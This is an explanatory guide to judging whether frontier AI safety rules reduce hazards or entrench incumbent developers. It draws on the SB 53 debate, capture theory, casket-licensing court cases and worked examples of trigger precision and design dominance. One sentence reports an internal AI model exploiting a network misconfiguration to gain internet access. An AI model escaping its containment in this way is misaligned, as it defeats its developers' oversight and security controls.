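# How to test whether an AI safety rule's mechanism fits the risk or favours incumbent companies

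## What it means for a rule to fit the risk or the incumbent

Governments have begun to write safety rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Some of these rules make developers publish their safety plans. Others would make them submit models to outside testing or get permission before a release. Almost every such proposal draws the objection that it shields the leading companies from competition more than the public from harm. The usual name for this is regulatory capture, which means, roughly, that an industry has turned regulation away from the public's interest and toward its own.

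The objection that a rule favours incumbents is sometimes right, but critics can raise it against nearly any rule, because most compliance work costs a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one. Judging whether the objection holds requires a close look at the rule's mechanism: whom it covers, what they must do, and what happens if they fail. It also requires a clear idea of who might gain. An incumbent is a company already established in the market a rule covers, here usually a leading AI developer. An entrant is a company trying to get into that market or to catch up with its leaders.

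### The dispute over Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was chiefly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration on many things.

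A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts any company with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also defended the company's opposition to a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate had voted down 99 to 1. Anthropic preferred a single federal standard, but the moratorium would have blocked state laws without creating one.

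This answers part of the charge, because a rule that startups need not follow can hardly raise their costs. But it leaves open whether publishing a safety protocol makes any accident less likely. Sacks had not asked about that either, and both men were arguing about who pays to comply.

In 2026 the heads of three leading AI developers each proposed a regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the plans. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a counterpart to the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred something like FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum modelled on the atomic energy agency. In August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast, Amodei wrote on X that the company tries to make proposals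 that slow the frontier companies down and favour smaller competitors. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, also quotes him as saying that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He is right about that, whatever the merits of his proposals. In the argument that followed, David Sacks dismissed any dedicated agency as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

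In September, Amodei called for the leading companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some of the necessary coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Felstead (2026) had warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent companies from agreeing to pause. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei thought a narrow antitrust waiver was necessary for certain safety conversations, and that Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one.

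Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, told the companies they could slow down if they wanted to. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also thought government approval of their models should not replace product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm their products cause. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Sacks also doubted the independence of METR, the outside evaluator that Amodei had named as a possible monitor.

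Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements and, as Stan points out, do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their theory doesn't require this, because companies can sincerely believe in a danger and still make an agreement that leaves their customers worse off.

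A week later the law professor Zephyr Teachout attacked the same requests from the other side. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she listed what the companies wanted: immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator for AI alone, and preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. While Sacks fears that a new agency would burden the industry too much, Teachout fears it would replace courts and state attorneys general, whom the industry finds harder to control. Both think companies are bending the law to their own use, but they can hardly be describing the same defect. In October a leak revealed a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted, which gave all sides a text to argue over.

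### Trigger, duty and consequence

A rule's mechanism has three parts. The trigger is the condition that brings a model or a company under the rule, the duty is what the company must then do, and the consequence is what happens if it does not. In SB 53, the trigger is training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and developers above the $500 million revenue line have heavier duties. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and they face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of the law.

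A mechanism fits the risk to the degree that it reaches and changes the conduct that causes the stated hazard. A failure in any one part of the mechanism can ruin the fit. Even the best-designed duty has no effect if the trigger misses the dangerous models. If a company can ignore the duty without consequence, the rule is only advice. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this last point against Amodei's plan to seat outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them.

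Three mechanisms come up again and again in proposals for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

Licensing requires a company to get permission before developing or releasing a model. It is the strongest of the common mechanisms because a company that is refused permission cannot sell the model. For the same reason, it lets the licensing agency, and anyone with influence over the agency, control who enters the market.

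A compute threshold triggers a rule when the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model reaches a set level. A developer can estimate the operation count before training starts, when there is no model to test. But the count doesn't measure what the model can do, so a regulator has to infer that.

An evaluation mandate is a legal duty to have models or safety practices tested or audited. Amodei included testing and auditing in the five principles for legislation he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The columnist Erick Erickson had already objected in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) that audits are fixed costs, which a large company can absorb easily and a startup cannot.

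One law can use a compute threshold to decide who is covered, a mandatory evaluation as the duty, and refusal of a licence as the consequence. The claim that compute thresholds favour incumbents is therefore incomplete, because the effect also depends on what the threshold triggers. A two-page notice is a much smaller burden than a year of testing.

### Where the charge comes from

Long before AI, people suspected that regulated companies like their regulation. In the classic statement of this view, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as paying them subsidies, fixing prices, holding back substitutes for their products and keeping out new rivals. A few firms with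 a great deal at stake will organise to get these favours, but the millions of customers who each lose a little won't organise to stop them.

Stigler's own evidence is more mixed than his slogan, because the rules he studied reflected both private interests and public reasons. He looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold trucks back and farmers wanted to use them. As his theory predicts, limits were looser in states with many farm trucks and in states where rail hauls were long and trucks threatened the railways less. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as an honest highway engineer would have recommended.

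Stigler did not fully explain why a company would welcome a rule that costs it money too. Steven Salop and David Scheffman did so in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a rule adds $1 to a leading firm's cost of serving each customer and $3 to the cost of its smaller rivals. The rivals raise their prices or cut back, and the market price goes up by $2. The leader now pays $1 more and earns $2 more on every customer it keeps. In general, the leader gains when the rule raises the price it can charge for its current output by more than it raises its average cost:

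Δp > ΔAC

The strategy can work without any rival going bankrupt or the leader selling at a loss. Under the same condition, it fails if a rule exempts the smaller rivals, because their costs rise little, the price barely moves, and the leader has to absorb the cost of complying. This is why the revenue exemption in SB 53 matters to Anthropic's defence, and why the exact revenue threshold matters too.

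Bruce Yandle, a regulatory economist, described the politics of regulation in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists in the American South campaigned for laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited when the legal shops were shut. The Baptists made the moral case and helped get the law enforced. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about the Baptists. The same kind of alliance formed in Arkansas in 2014, when liquor stores in counties that allowed alcohol sales joined local churches to oppose legalising sales across the state, because the stores were worried about new competitors.

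In the AI version, safety advocates are the Baptists and the leading developers are the bootleggers. The comparison is apt in a way critics tend to overlook, because Yandle's Baptists believed what they said. Their argument isn't false just because an ally profits from it, but the alliance does affect which rule is chosen. A surtax on Sunday sales might have cut Sunday drinking as much as the ban did, and the state would have collected the money instead of the bootleggers. Yandle's story is useful for thinking about coalitions, though no one has systematically tested it as a theory.

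None of this defines capture, and people use the word for any rule that some company likes. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They say capture occurs when regulation, in law or in application, moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Because this definition requires intent and action by the industry, a clumsy rule that merely happens to suit large firms is a bad rule but not capture. Lobbying by a company isn't capture either if the public got what it needed. Step 5 covers how much proof each element requires.

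### Two directions of capture

Stigler had in mind regulation that keeps competitors out, or entry-barrier capture. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American cities. The board was created in 1938 and did not approve a new trunk carrier in forty years, as Erickson's column also notes. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, offers a hypothetical closer to safety rules, in which brand-name drug companies design an approval process for generic drugs so costly that none reach the market.

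Capture can also weaken, delay or remove rules that an industry would otherwise face, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture. A moratorium on state AI laws with no federal standard to replace them would be an example if companies had obtained it to escape duties that the public needed. Teachout accuses the AI companies of pushing for such a moratorium. However, Anthropic opposed the one that reached the Senate, as its 2025 statement shows, so the accusation needs to be tested for each company.

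Entry barriers and corrosion call for opposite remedies. A legislator can reduce an entry barrier by lightening the rule or exempting small firms, but countering corrosion requires strengthening the rule, which may mean removing an exemption. A single proposal can create both problems. A federal licensing agency that displaced product liability could keep startups out of the market while protecting licensed companies from lawsuits, which is close to what Sacks alleged in September.

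### Fit and advantage are separate questions

A rule may reduce the hazard, give incumbents an edge over their competitors, do both, or do neither.

| | Gives incumbents an edge | Gives incumbents little or no edge |
|---|---|---|
| **Fits the hazard** | Food-safety rules for restaurants: they reach the kitchens where the danger arises, and big chains comply more cheaply | Product liability for cars: a maker pays for the injuries its cars cause, so the bill follows the harm |
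| **Does not fit the hazard** | Mississippi's old ban on liquor: drinking went on, and the bootleggers had the trade to themselves | A hypothetical duty to admit outside evaluators that binds only the largest AI developers and carries no penalty |

Kahn uses restaurant rules as an example. He grants that large chains probably find them easier to follow, but the public is plainly better off with them, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Mississippi's ban on alcohol did the reverse, helping bootleggers without protecting the public. The writer Willie Morris, who grew up there, remembered bootleggers who stayed open at all hours and would sell to customers of any age, which no licensed shop could have done. Car liability fits its category only roughly, since a lawsuit that a large manufacturer survives could put a small one out of business.

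Much of the public argument about AI rules confuses whether a rule favours incumbents with whether it fits the risk. A testing requirement may be easier for Anthropic than for a startup and still be about safety, like the restaurant rules. The next question is whether some other design would protect the public as well and favour the incumbents less. Defenders make the matching mistake when they assume that a rule works because it spares small companies. Amodei's exemption is good evidence that SB 53 spares small companies, but no evidence that it prevents disasters, since a rule can burden only the largest companies and still do nothing to reduce the risk.

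Corrosive capture is easy to miss here because the columns compare incumbents only with their competitors. A rule that lobbyists have weakened may benefit every company equally, so that none gains an edge over the others but the public loses. Such a rule belongs in the bottom right, where someone looking only for entry barriers would find nothing wrong.

### The five steps

Testing the charge against a particular rule takes five steps.

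1. Trace how the rule would reduce the hazard, from its trigger through its duty to its consequence.
2. Compare it with counterfactual designs, meaning other rules that legislators could have written for the same hazard.
3. Work out the cost incidence, which is how the cost of the rule falls across firms of different sizes and kinds.
4. Find out who wrote the text, who changed it, and whom each change helped.
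5. Weigh all of this evidence together and reach a verdict on fit, on incumbent advantage and on capture.

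## Step 1: Trace how the rule is supposed to reduce the hazard

A bill on advanced AI usually states a purpose, such as protecting the public from catastrophic risks. Nobody can check a purpose like that, because it leaves out who would do the harm and what the bill would make anyone do differently. An analyst has to rewrite it as a chain of claims, each of which could turn out to be false. Six questions produce the chain:

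1. Who could cause the harm?
2. By what act?
3. Does the trigger cover the companies and models involved?
4. What does the duty make a covered company do that it would not have done anyway?
5. If the company fails, who finds out?
6. Can whoever finds out do anything about it in time?

It helps to answer questions 1 and 2 before reading the bill's duties, and to take one hazard at a time, because a rule that works well against one may do nothing about the others. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) lists ten kinds of harm that people cite when they call for AI regulation, from biased bail algorithms to engineered pandemics. It criticises advocates for often being vague about which of these harms a proposal addresses.

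### A chain for biological weapons

Suppose the hazard is a model that materially helps someone make a biological weapon. "Materially" excludes help that the person could easily have got from a search engine, a library or another model, since that adds little danger. Making the weapon is already a serious crime, so another prohibition would do little to deter them. A rule for AI developers has to work through what the developers control, mainly what the model will help with and who can get hold of it.

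The weapon-maker can get access to the model in two ways. One is to open an account with the developer's service and get the model to answer despite its safeguards. The other is to obtain the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, and run a private copy with the safeguards removed. Someone has to steal the weights first, unless the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them.

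A duty to publish a safety plan fails at question 4. A company can comply by publishing any plan, whatever it contains, and publishing it doesn't change how the model answers requests. Publication may still lead to change if customers, journalists or insurers put pressure on companies with poor plans, so the analyst should look for evidence of that pressure. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their plans, which fixes the problem for any company whose plan contains a useful commitment. The weak point is then question 5, because outsiders must find out whether the company kept that commitment.

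Securing the weights makes theft harder, but this duty fails question 2 because it addresses only one of the acts that lead to the harm. It doesn't prevent misuse through an ordinary account, which doesn't require stealing the weights, or misuse of weights that a developer has already released.

A duty to report incidents fails at question 6 if the incident is an outbreak, because the report comes too late to prevent it. Reports of near misses are more useful. A developer might tell an agency that users had found a way round its biological safeguards, and the agency could then warn other developers, provided it had the authority to act and staff who understood the report. If the weapon-maker runs a downloaded copy of the model on a private computer, the duty fails earlier, at question 5, because the developer never learns what the model was asked.

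A bill could impose all three duties and still leave open the simplest route, in which a person with an account asks the model for help and gets it. None of the duties requires the developer to find out whether its model can give this kind of help, or to stop it from doing so. An analyst who checked the duties one by one could miss this gap, because each duty does some good.

### The trigger as a classifier

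Question 3 calls for some arithmetic. A trigger sorts models into those the rule covers and those it does not, much as a medical test sorts patients, and it can go wrong in both directions. It can miss hazardous models, and it can catch harmless ones. Two measures describe how well it does, and statisticians call them recall and precision:

Recall = hazardous models covered ÷ all hazardous models

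Precision = hazardous models covered ÷ all models covered

In this invented example, developers release 200 models in a year, and 10 of them could materially help someone make a biological weapon. Legislators are choosing between a narrow trigger and a wide one.

| | Narrow trigger | Wide trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 20 | 60 |
| Hazardous models covered | 8 | 9 |
| Recall: share of hazardous models covered | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% |
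| Precision: share of covered models that are hazardous | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% | 9 ÷ 60 = 15% |

The wide trigger covers 40 more models to catch one more hazardous one. That may be worthwhile if the duty is light, but a heavy duty burdens the developers of 39 more harmless models. Many of them are likely to be smaller companies, because a wider trigger usually covers more of the smaller developers. A trigger that covers many harmless models can therefore burden entrants even if nobody intended it to.

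Narrowing a trigger to spare small companies can leave some hazardous models uncovered. If a company below SB 53's revenue threshold trains such a model, the law's heavier duties don't apply to that company.

Both measures count every hazardous model equally, although missing a model that millions of people have downloaded is worse than missing one that sits unused. It may therefore make sense to weight models by how widely people use them. The missed models may also share a trait, such as small size. Guha and colleagues point to a drug-discovery model, much smaller than a chatbot's language model, that generated 40,000 molecules with high predicted toxicity in under six hours. A trigger based on size would miss every model like this, and a determined weapon-maker would have good reason to use one.

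The number of hazardous models is harder to determine because it requires testing both covered and uncovered models. An analyst can count the models that a real threshold covers but will usually have to estimate how many dangerous ones it misses. It is better to try a range of estimates and check whether the conclusion about the trigger changes than to use a single estimate without disclosing the uncertainty.

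### Mismatched rules and conflicting aims

Guha and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists based mostly at Stanford, call failures in such chains regulatory misalignment, a term borrowed from the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. A rule may fail to advance the value behind it (regulatory mismatch), or it may advance that value at the expense of another (value conflict).

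Mismatch can arise at several points, because legislators have to turn a value into an objective that someone can check, and companies then have to turn that objective into behaviour. In hiring, for example, guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats selecting a protected group at less than 80% of the majority group's rate as a sign of discrimination, and many companies have adopted this figure as a target for their algorithms. A common way to reach the target is to remove data that correlate strongly with a protected characteristic such as race. Those data may also be the best predictors of job performance, in which case the company meets the objective with an algorithm that is less accurate and not obviously fairer.

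A rule can also require a technical method without ensuring that it protects anyone. Differential privacy, for example, protects personal data by adding statistical noise, and two numerical settings determine how much protection it gives. If a rule requires differential privacy but lets each company choose the settings, a company can choose values so large that they protect nobody. An AI bill that required "state-of-the-art safeguards" without saying what they must withstand would have a similar weakness.

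In a value conflict, the rule can work as intended and still undermine another goal. Collecting less personal data protects privacy, but a government agency that does not know people's race cannot tell whether it treats racial groups equally. When a presidential order told federal agencies to assess their own fairness, 21 out of 25 reported that data problems got in the way. Restricting access to computing power might lower the risk of catastrophe but also make it harder for new companies to build models that compete with those of incumbents.

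The distinction matters when a rule is accused of favouring incumbents. If restricting computing power does reduce the risk, people can reasonably disagree about whether the reduction justifies the harm to entrants. A mismatched rule may do the same harm without reducing the risk.

Even a well-aimed duty fails if nobody can carry it out, so Guha and colleagues also test whether a rule is technically and institutionally feasible. A rule is technically feasible if engineers have an agreed way to do what it requires. A law might order companies to put a hidden watermark in AI-generated text, for instance, but when the paper appeared, experts disagreed about whether any such mark was reliable. A rule is institutionally feasible if the government has the people and organisation to administer it. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in 2022 went into public service, and Guha and colleagues thought no American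 agency was well placed to audit AI systems. Of the six questions, technical infeasibility breaks the chain at question 4, and institutional infeasibility breaks it at 5 or 6. The paper finds both problems in licensing, among other proposals.

Opponents of a rule can overuse the institutional test. Legislators can pay for staff, so an agency's present weakness may be a reason to fund it and start the rule later rather than drop the rule. Guha and colleagues want governments to act despite weak capacity, beginning by collecting reports of harmful events and overseeing outside audits. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), an earlier summary by the same team, explains that misaligned rules are almost certain while only a few self-interested companies know what the risks are. On this view, incident reporting may do little to stop a particular biological weapon but still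 teach the government enough to write a better rule later, a benefit that the chain for biological weapons leaves out. A bill whose stated purpose is only to inform the government should have its own chain, ending in a decision that the information could improve.

The paper is less convincing on biological weapons themselves. It discusses a 2023 exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots. The chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and outlined how someone might make them. According to the paper, Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers, and the extra danger from language models was still unclear. Comparing chatbots with other available sources is the right test. But the result applies to the chatbots of 2023, and models have improved so much since then that anyone judging a current bill would have to repeat the comparison.

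They also argue that restricting large open models might not fully achieve its aim, because adversaries could use smaller or proprietary ones. The rule's effect depends on how good those substitutes are. If another model offers nearly the same help just as easily, the rule achieves very little. But a weapon-maker has to get every step right, from the design to the materials and the laboratory work, so a rule that makes one step much harder can be worth having even if some people get around it.

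### How courts test means against ends

Judges have been asking whether rules serve their stated purposes for much longer than AI policy analysts have, and some of their methods transfer well. In the European Union, courts use a proportionality review with three parts:

- **Suitability:** can the measure achieve its legitimate aim?
- **Necessity:** would a less burdensome measure achieve the aim equally well?
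- **Proportionality in the strict sense:** are the disadvantages out of proportion to the aim?

The EU's Court of Justice applied this review in *Fedesa* (1990), a challenge to a ban on giving growth hormones to farm animals. It upheld the ban because, where lawmakers have wide discretion, it overturns a measure only if the measure is manifestly inappropriate. The six questions test suitability. Necessity requires comparing the rule with other designs, which Step 2 covers.

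The same court also checks whether a rule is consistent. Austrian law required a new dental clinic to show that its area needed one, but did not require this of group practices offering much the same treatment. In *Hartlauer* (2009), the court held that because of this exemption, the law did not consistently pursue its stated aim of protecting the health system. An analyst can likewise check whether an AI bill covers every kind of company that creates the danger it targets.

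American courts demand far less of ordinary economic laws. Under rational-basis review, a law survives if it is rationally related to a legitimate government interest, and the judge may supply a reason that the legislature never gave. Very few laws fail this test, yet two federal appeals courts struck down rules that let only licensed funeral directors sell caskets, while another upheld a nearly identical rule.

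In 1972, Tennessee began requiring casket sellers to hold a funeral licence. The licence took two years of training, and students testified that caskets and urns made up no more than 5% of the curriculum at the state's only accredited mortuary school. In *Craigmiles v. Giles*, Judge Boggs (2002) tested each of the state's reasons by asking what the licence changed. The state said the licence protected public health, but the casket shops handled no bodies, and Tennessee allowed burial in a homemade casket or in none at all. The state also set no standard that would lead funeral directors to sell safer caskets. The only systematic difference was that funeral directors' caskets cost more than the independent shops', with typical mark-ups of 250% to 600%.

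Tennessee also argued that licensing protected customers from fraud. Boggs replied that fraud was already illegal for every shop, and that the legislature could have applied its special rules on funeral sales to casket shops without making the owners train as funeral directors. The only purpose the licence served well was shielding funeral directors from competition, and the court did not accept that purpose as legitimate.

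The same method applies to AI. Suppose a bill requires companies to hold a licence, with the aim of protecting model weights from theft. If the licence conditions include no security standard, licensed companies' weights will be no safer than anyone else's, just as licensed funeral directors' caskets were no safer. If a security standard would protect the weights without a licence, the bill's sponsors should explain what the licence adds.

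Louisiana's version of the rule applied to the monks of St. Joseph Abbey, who began selling plain wooden caskets for $1,500 and $2,000 after they lost their timber income to Hurricane Katrina. To sell them legally, the monks would have needed a parlour for thirty people, embalming facilities and a full-time funeral director, whose compulsory training included nothing about caskets. The state board, which by law drew eight of its nine members from the funeral industry, ordered them to stop.

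In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille*, Judge Higginbotham (2013) checked Louisiana's reasons for giving funeral homes the exclusive right to sell caskets against the rule's history and related law. He accepted that a state may favour an industry when doing so also serves the public, and that a court may supply the justification afterwards, but he wrote that the rationale "cannot be fantasy". Residents could already buy caskets online from sellers in other states. They had to hire a funeral director for the burial anyway, and the director's basic fee of $3,000 to $4,000 included advice on caskets, wherever the casket came from. The state's consumer-protection law already covered every casket seller. The exclusive right therefore added no protection.

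An analyst can read an AI rule the same way, together with everything it leaves unrestricted. A foreign open-weight model is comparable to the casket from another state. If a bill restricts American models while anyone can download an equally capable foreign one, its sponsors need to explain who it would stop from making a weapon.

The Tenth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Powers v. Harris* (2004), which concerned Oklahoma's licence for selling caskets. Applicants had to complete sixty credit hours of study and a year's apprenticeship, during which they had to embalm twenty-five bodies. The trial court found a "substantial misfit" because less than 5% of the required training related directly to selling caskets. The appeals court did not dispute this. It upheld the law because it considered protecting an in-state industry a legitimate interest in itself, as long as the law broke no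 other federal rule, and the licence plainly served that interest. One of the three judges agreed with the result but would not endorse protectionism as an aim.

The casket sellers' lawyers, Lester, Kmiec and colleagues (2004), pointed out in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to the Supreme Court that Oklahoma gave funeral directors the exclusive right to sell caskets in 1989, a year after federal regulators told the industry they might ban the fees funeral homes charged customers who brought their own caskets. This is the losing side's account, and timing alone proves little about motive. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2005, leaving the appeals courts in disagreement. Higginbotham later wrote that none of the precedents cited in *Powers* supported protection for its own sake. Oklahoma still has the law. A couple the state fined $4,000 sued over it in February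 2026 (Kiowa County Press, *Oklahoma couple challenges casket law after state hands them $4,000 fine*), and a county court has let their case proceed (Funeral Director Daily, *Oklahoma family business gets initial court win to move forward*).

*Powers* shows why a court's approval should not be treated as evidence that a rule works. The judges required no evidence for the legislature's assumptions and refused to consider whether another scheme would have done better. As unelected judges, they were reasonably unwilling to replace the legislature's idea of the public good with their own. Analysts cannot strike down a rule, so they do not need to hold back in the same way.

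The judges also felt obliged to consider every plausible purpose for the law, including ones that neither side had raised. An analyst should do the same before deciding that a rule serves only the industry, because a bill that does nothing about biological weapons might still help police investigate fraud. Sometimes the other purpose will be to protect companies from competition. If legislators say openly that they want to shelter domestic AI companies from foreign competitors, a rule that does so fits its aim very well, and critics will have to dispute the aim itself.

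## Step 2: Compare the rule with other designs for the same hazard

A rule that reduces a hazard may still be a bad choice if another rule would reduce it just as much and keep fewer companies out of the market. Almost any safety rule will discourage some startups, so showing that a licensing bill would do so proves little. It is more useful to estimate how many more startups the bill would discourage than the least restrictive rule that gives the same protection, because safety cannot explain that difference. Judge Boggs made a comparison of this kind in the Tennessee casket case, when he named a less restrictive rule that would have dealt with fraud.

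### Choosing the alternatives

An analyst should compare a bill with at least five alternatives: no new rule, better use of existing law, a lighter duty, a different trigger and a different enforcer.

Companies keep changing what they do even without a new rule. A guide to regulatory analysis from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, recommends a baseline that estimates what companies and consumers already do, what they know and what they are likely to do soon. If a developer already tests its models for help with biological weapons, a testing mandate adds only the tests the developer would have skipped. The baseline for a federal bill that would preempt SB 53 has to include SB 53, or the bill gets credit for duties that large developers already have in California.

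Most malicious uses of AI are already crimes. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) accepts this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* but doubts that existing law is enough. If someone used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each one, while the developer might have no duty to prevent the next 10,000.

The other three alternatives should each change only one part of the bill. If a bill requires safety tests and then government approval before a release, an analyst can keep the tests and remove the approval. If the protection hardly changes, the approval was mainly a barrier to entry. The analyst can also make the trigger depend on the company rather than the model, as Ball prefers, or change the enforcer, which could be an agency, a court, an insurer or a private overseer.

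### What each kind of rule suits

Public disclosure suits hazards that readers can do something about. A hospital can use published error rates to choose between two chatbots, but reading a developer's safety plan doesn't help people avoid a weapon that someone else builds with AI.

Registration suits a government that does not know what companies are building. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) describes a registry that she and two colleagues first proposed in 2023. Developers of the most advanced models would confidentially tell the government how much computing power and data they used, what tests they ran and what they know about the risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard, so Hadfield expects the burden to be modest for both large and small companies.

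Her proposal would also require commercial buyers to check that a model was registered, so the government could halt its use by suspending the registration. An analyst should treat this power as a separate design, because a registry that lets the government take a model off the market has much of the force of a licence.

Security standards suit the theft of model weights and the escape of models from the systems where companies train them. Lorica, an AI commentator who is generally wary of new regulation, considers these standards the least controversial of the current proposals. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), he reports that an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration in September to gain limited internet access, and that the company then paused some of its training. A security standard could have required the company to check for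 such misconfigurations.

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. It works best when harms are frequent, victims can show who caused them, and the company can afford the damages. The damages from a catastrophe would be more than any company could pay. The system is also expensive to run. According to Ball, about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

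The effect of liability on competition is hard to predict. Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money, which may be the incumbent. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on a model from Anthropic. If Manus had harmed someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm. But liability could also hurt companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Some of them release open weights and cannot control how people use them. Ball expects courts to end up holding such companies responsible however careful they were.

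Compulsory insurance covers damages that a company cannot pay itself, up to the limit of the policy. It also gives insurers a reason to inspect their customers and charge careless ones more. This works for cars because insurers have records of millions of accidents. Lorica doubts that they could price the risks of frontier models, for which they have little history. An insurer that cannot tell a safe developer from a dangerous one may charge both the same high premium, or refuse to cover a newcomer at all.

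### The dominance test

Once the analyst has a list of designs, the comparison goes as follows:

1. Write down the hazard, the baseline, and each design's trigger, duty and consequence.
2. Estimate how much of the hazard each design would remove and how many entrants it would deter.
3. Hold protection constant: among designs that protect about equally well, find the one that deters the fewest entrants.
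4. Hold the burden constant: among designs that deter about the same number of entrants, find the one that protects best.
5. Discard every dominated design, then change the assumptions one at a time and see whether the result holds.

One design dominates another if it protects better or deters fewer entrants, and is no worse on the other measure. For example, a rule is dominated if another design protects equally well and deters fewer entrants. Someone who cares only about safety and competition has no reason to choose a dominated rule.

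In this invented example, the hazard is again a biological weapon made with a model's help. The weapon-maker either misuses an ordinary account or steals the weights, and 20 companies are trying to enter the market. A design's total protection is the harm it prevents by each route, weighted by that route's share of the risk:

Total = (misuse share × misuse harm prevented) + (theft share × theft harm prevented)

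| Design | Misuse harm prevented | Theft harm prevented | Total if theft is 20% of the risk | Total if theft is 10% of the risk | Entrants deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, granted after misuse tests | 75% | 0% | 60% | 67.5% | 8 |
| Testing duty and security standard, backed by fines | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 5 |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 5 |
| Security standard alone | 0% | 60% | 12% | 6% | 2 |

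The table assumes that an agency checking tests before release catches more than one that imposes fines afterwards, so the licence does better against misuse. But the licence has no security condition, so it does nothing about theft.

If theft makes up 20% of the risk, the licence and the testing duty with a security standard both remove 60% of the hazard. The licence is dominated because it deters eight entrants, while the testing duty with a security standard deters five. Compulsory insurance also deters five but removes only 30% of the hazard, so it is dominated too. The security standard on its own is not dominated, because it deters only two entrants, fewer than any other design. The test cannot determine whether the extra protection from adding the testing duty is worth losing three more entrants, so legislators have to decide.

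If theft is only 10% of the risk, the licence removes 67.5% of the hazard, more than any other design in the table. It is no longer dominated, although it still deters the most entrants. The licence protects best whenever theft is below 20% of the risk, the point at which 75% of the misuse share equals 60% of the whole. If theft made up more than about 56% of the risk, even the security standard alone would dominate the licence.

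Critics and defenders of the licence may therefore disagree only about how likely theft is. An analyst who finds that a dispute depends on one such estimate should report it, so that both sides know which evidence to look for.

The test can also help sponsors improve the bill. If theft were 20% of the risk, a licence that included the security standard would remove 72% of the hazard. Even if the new condition deterred a ninth entrant, no other design in the table would dominate the combined rule. A licence that fails the test may be missing a condition, so its sponsors should get the chance to add one.

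Real estimates will be much rougher than these. The number of entrants deterred depends on how much compliance costs firms of different sizes, which Step 3 covers. It is safer to give each figure a plausible range and call a design dominated only if it loses to another throughout that range.

### Official tools for comparing designs

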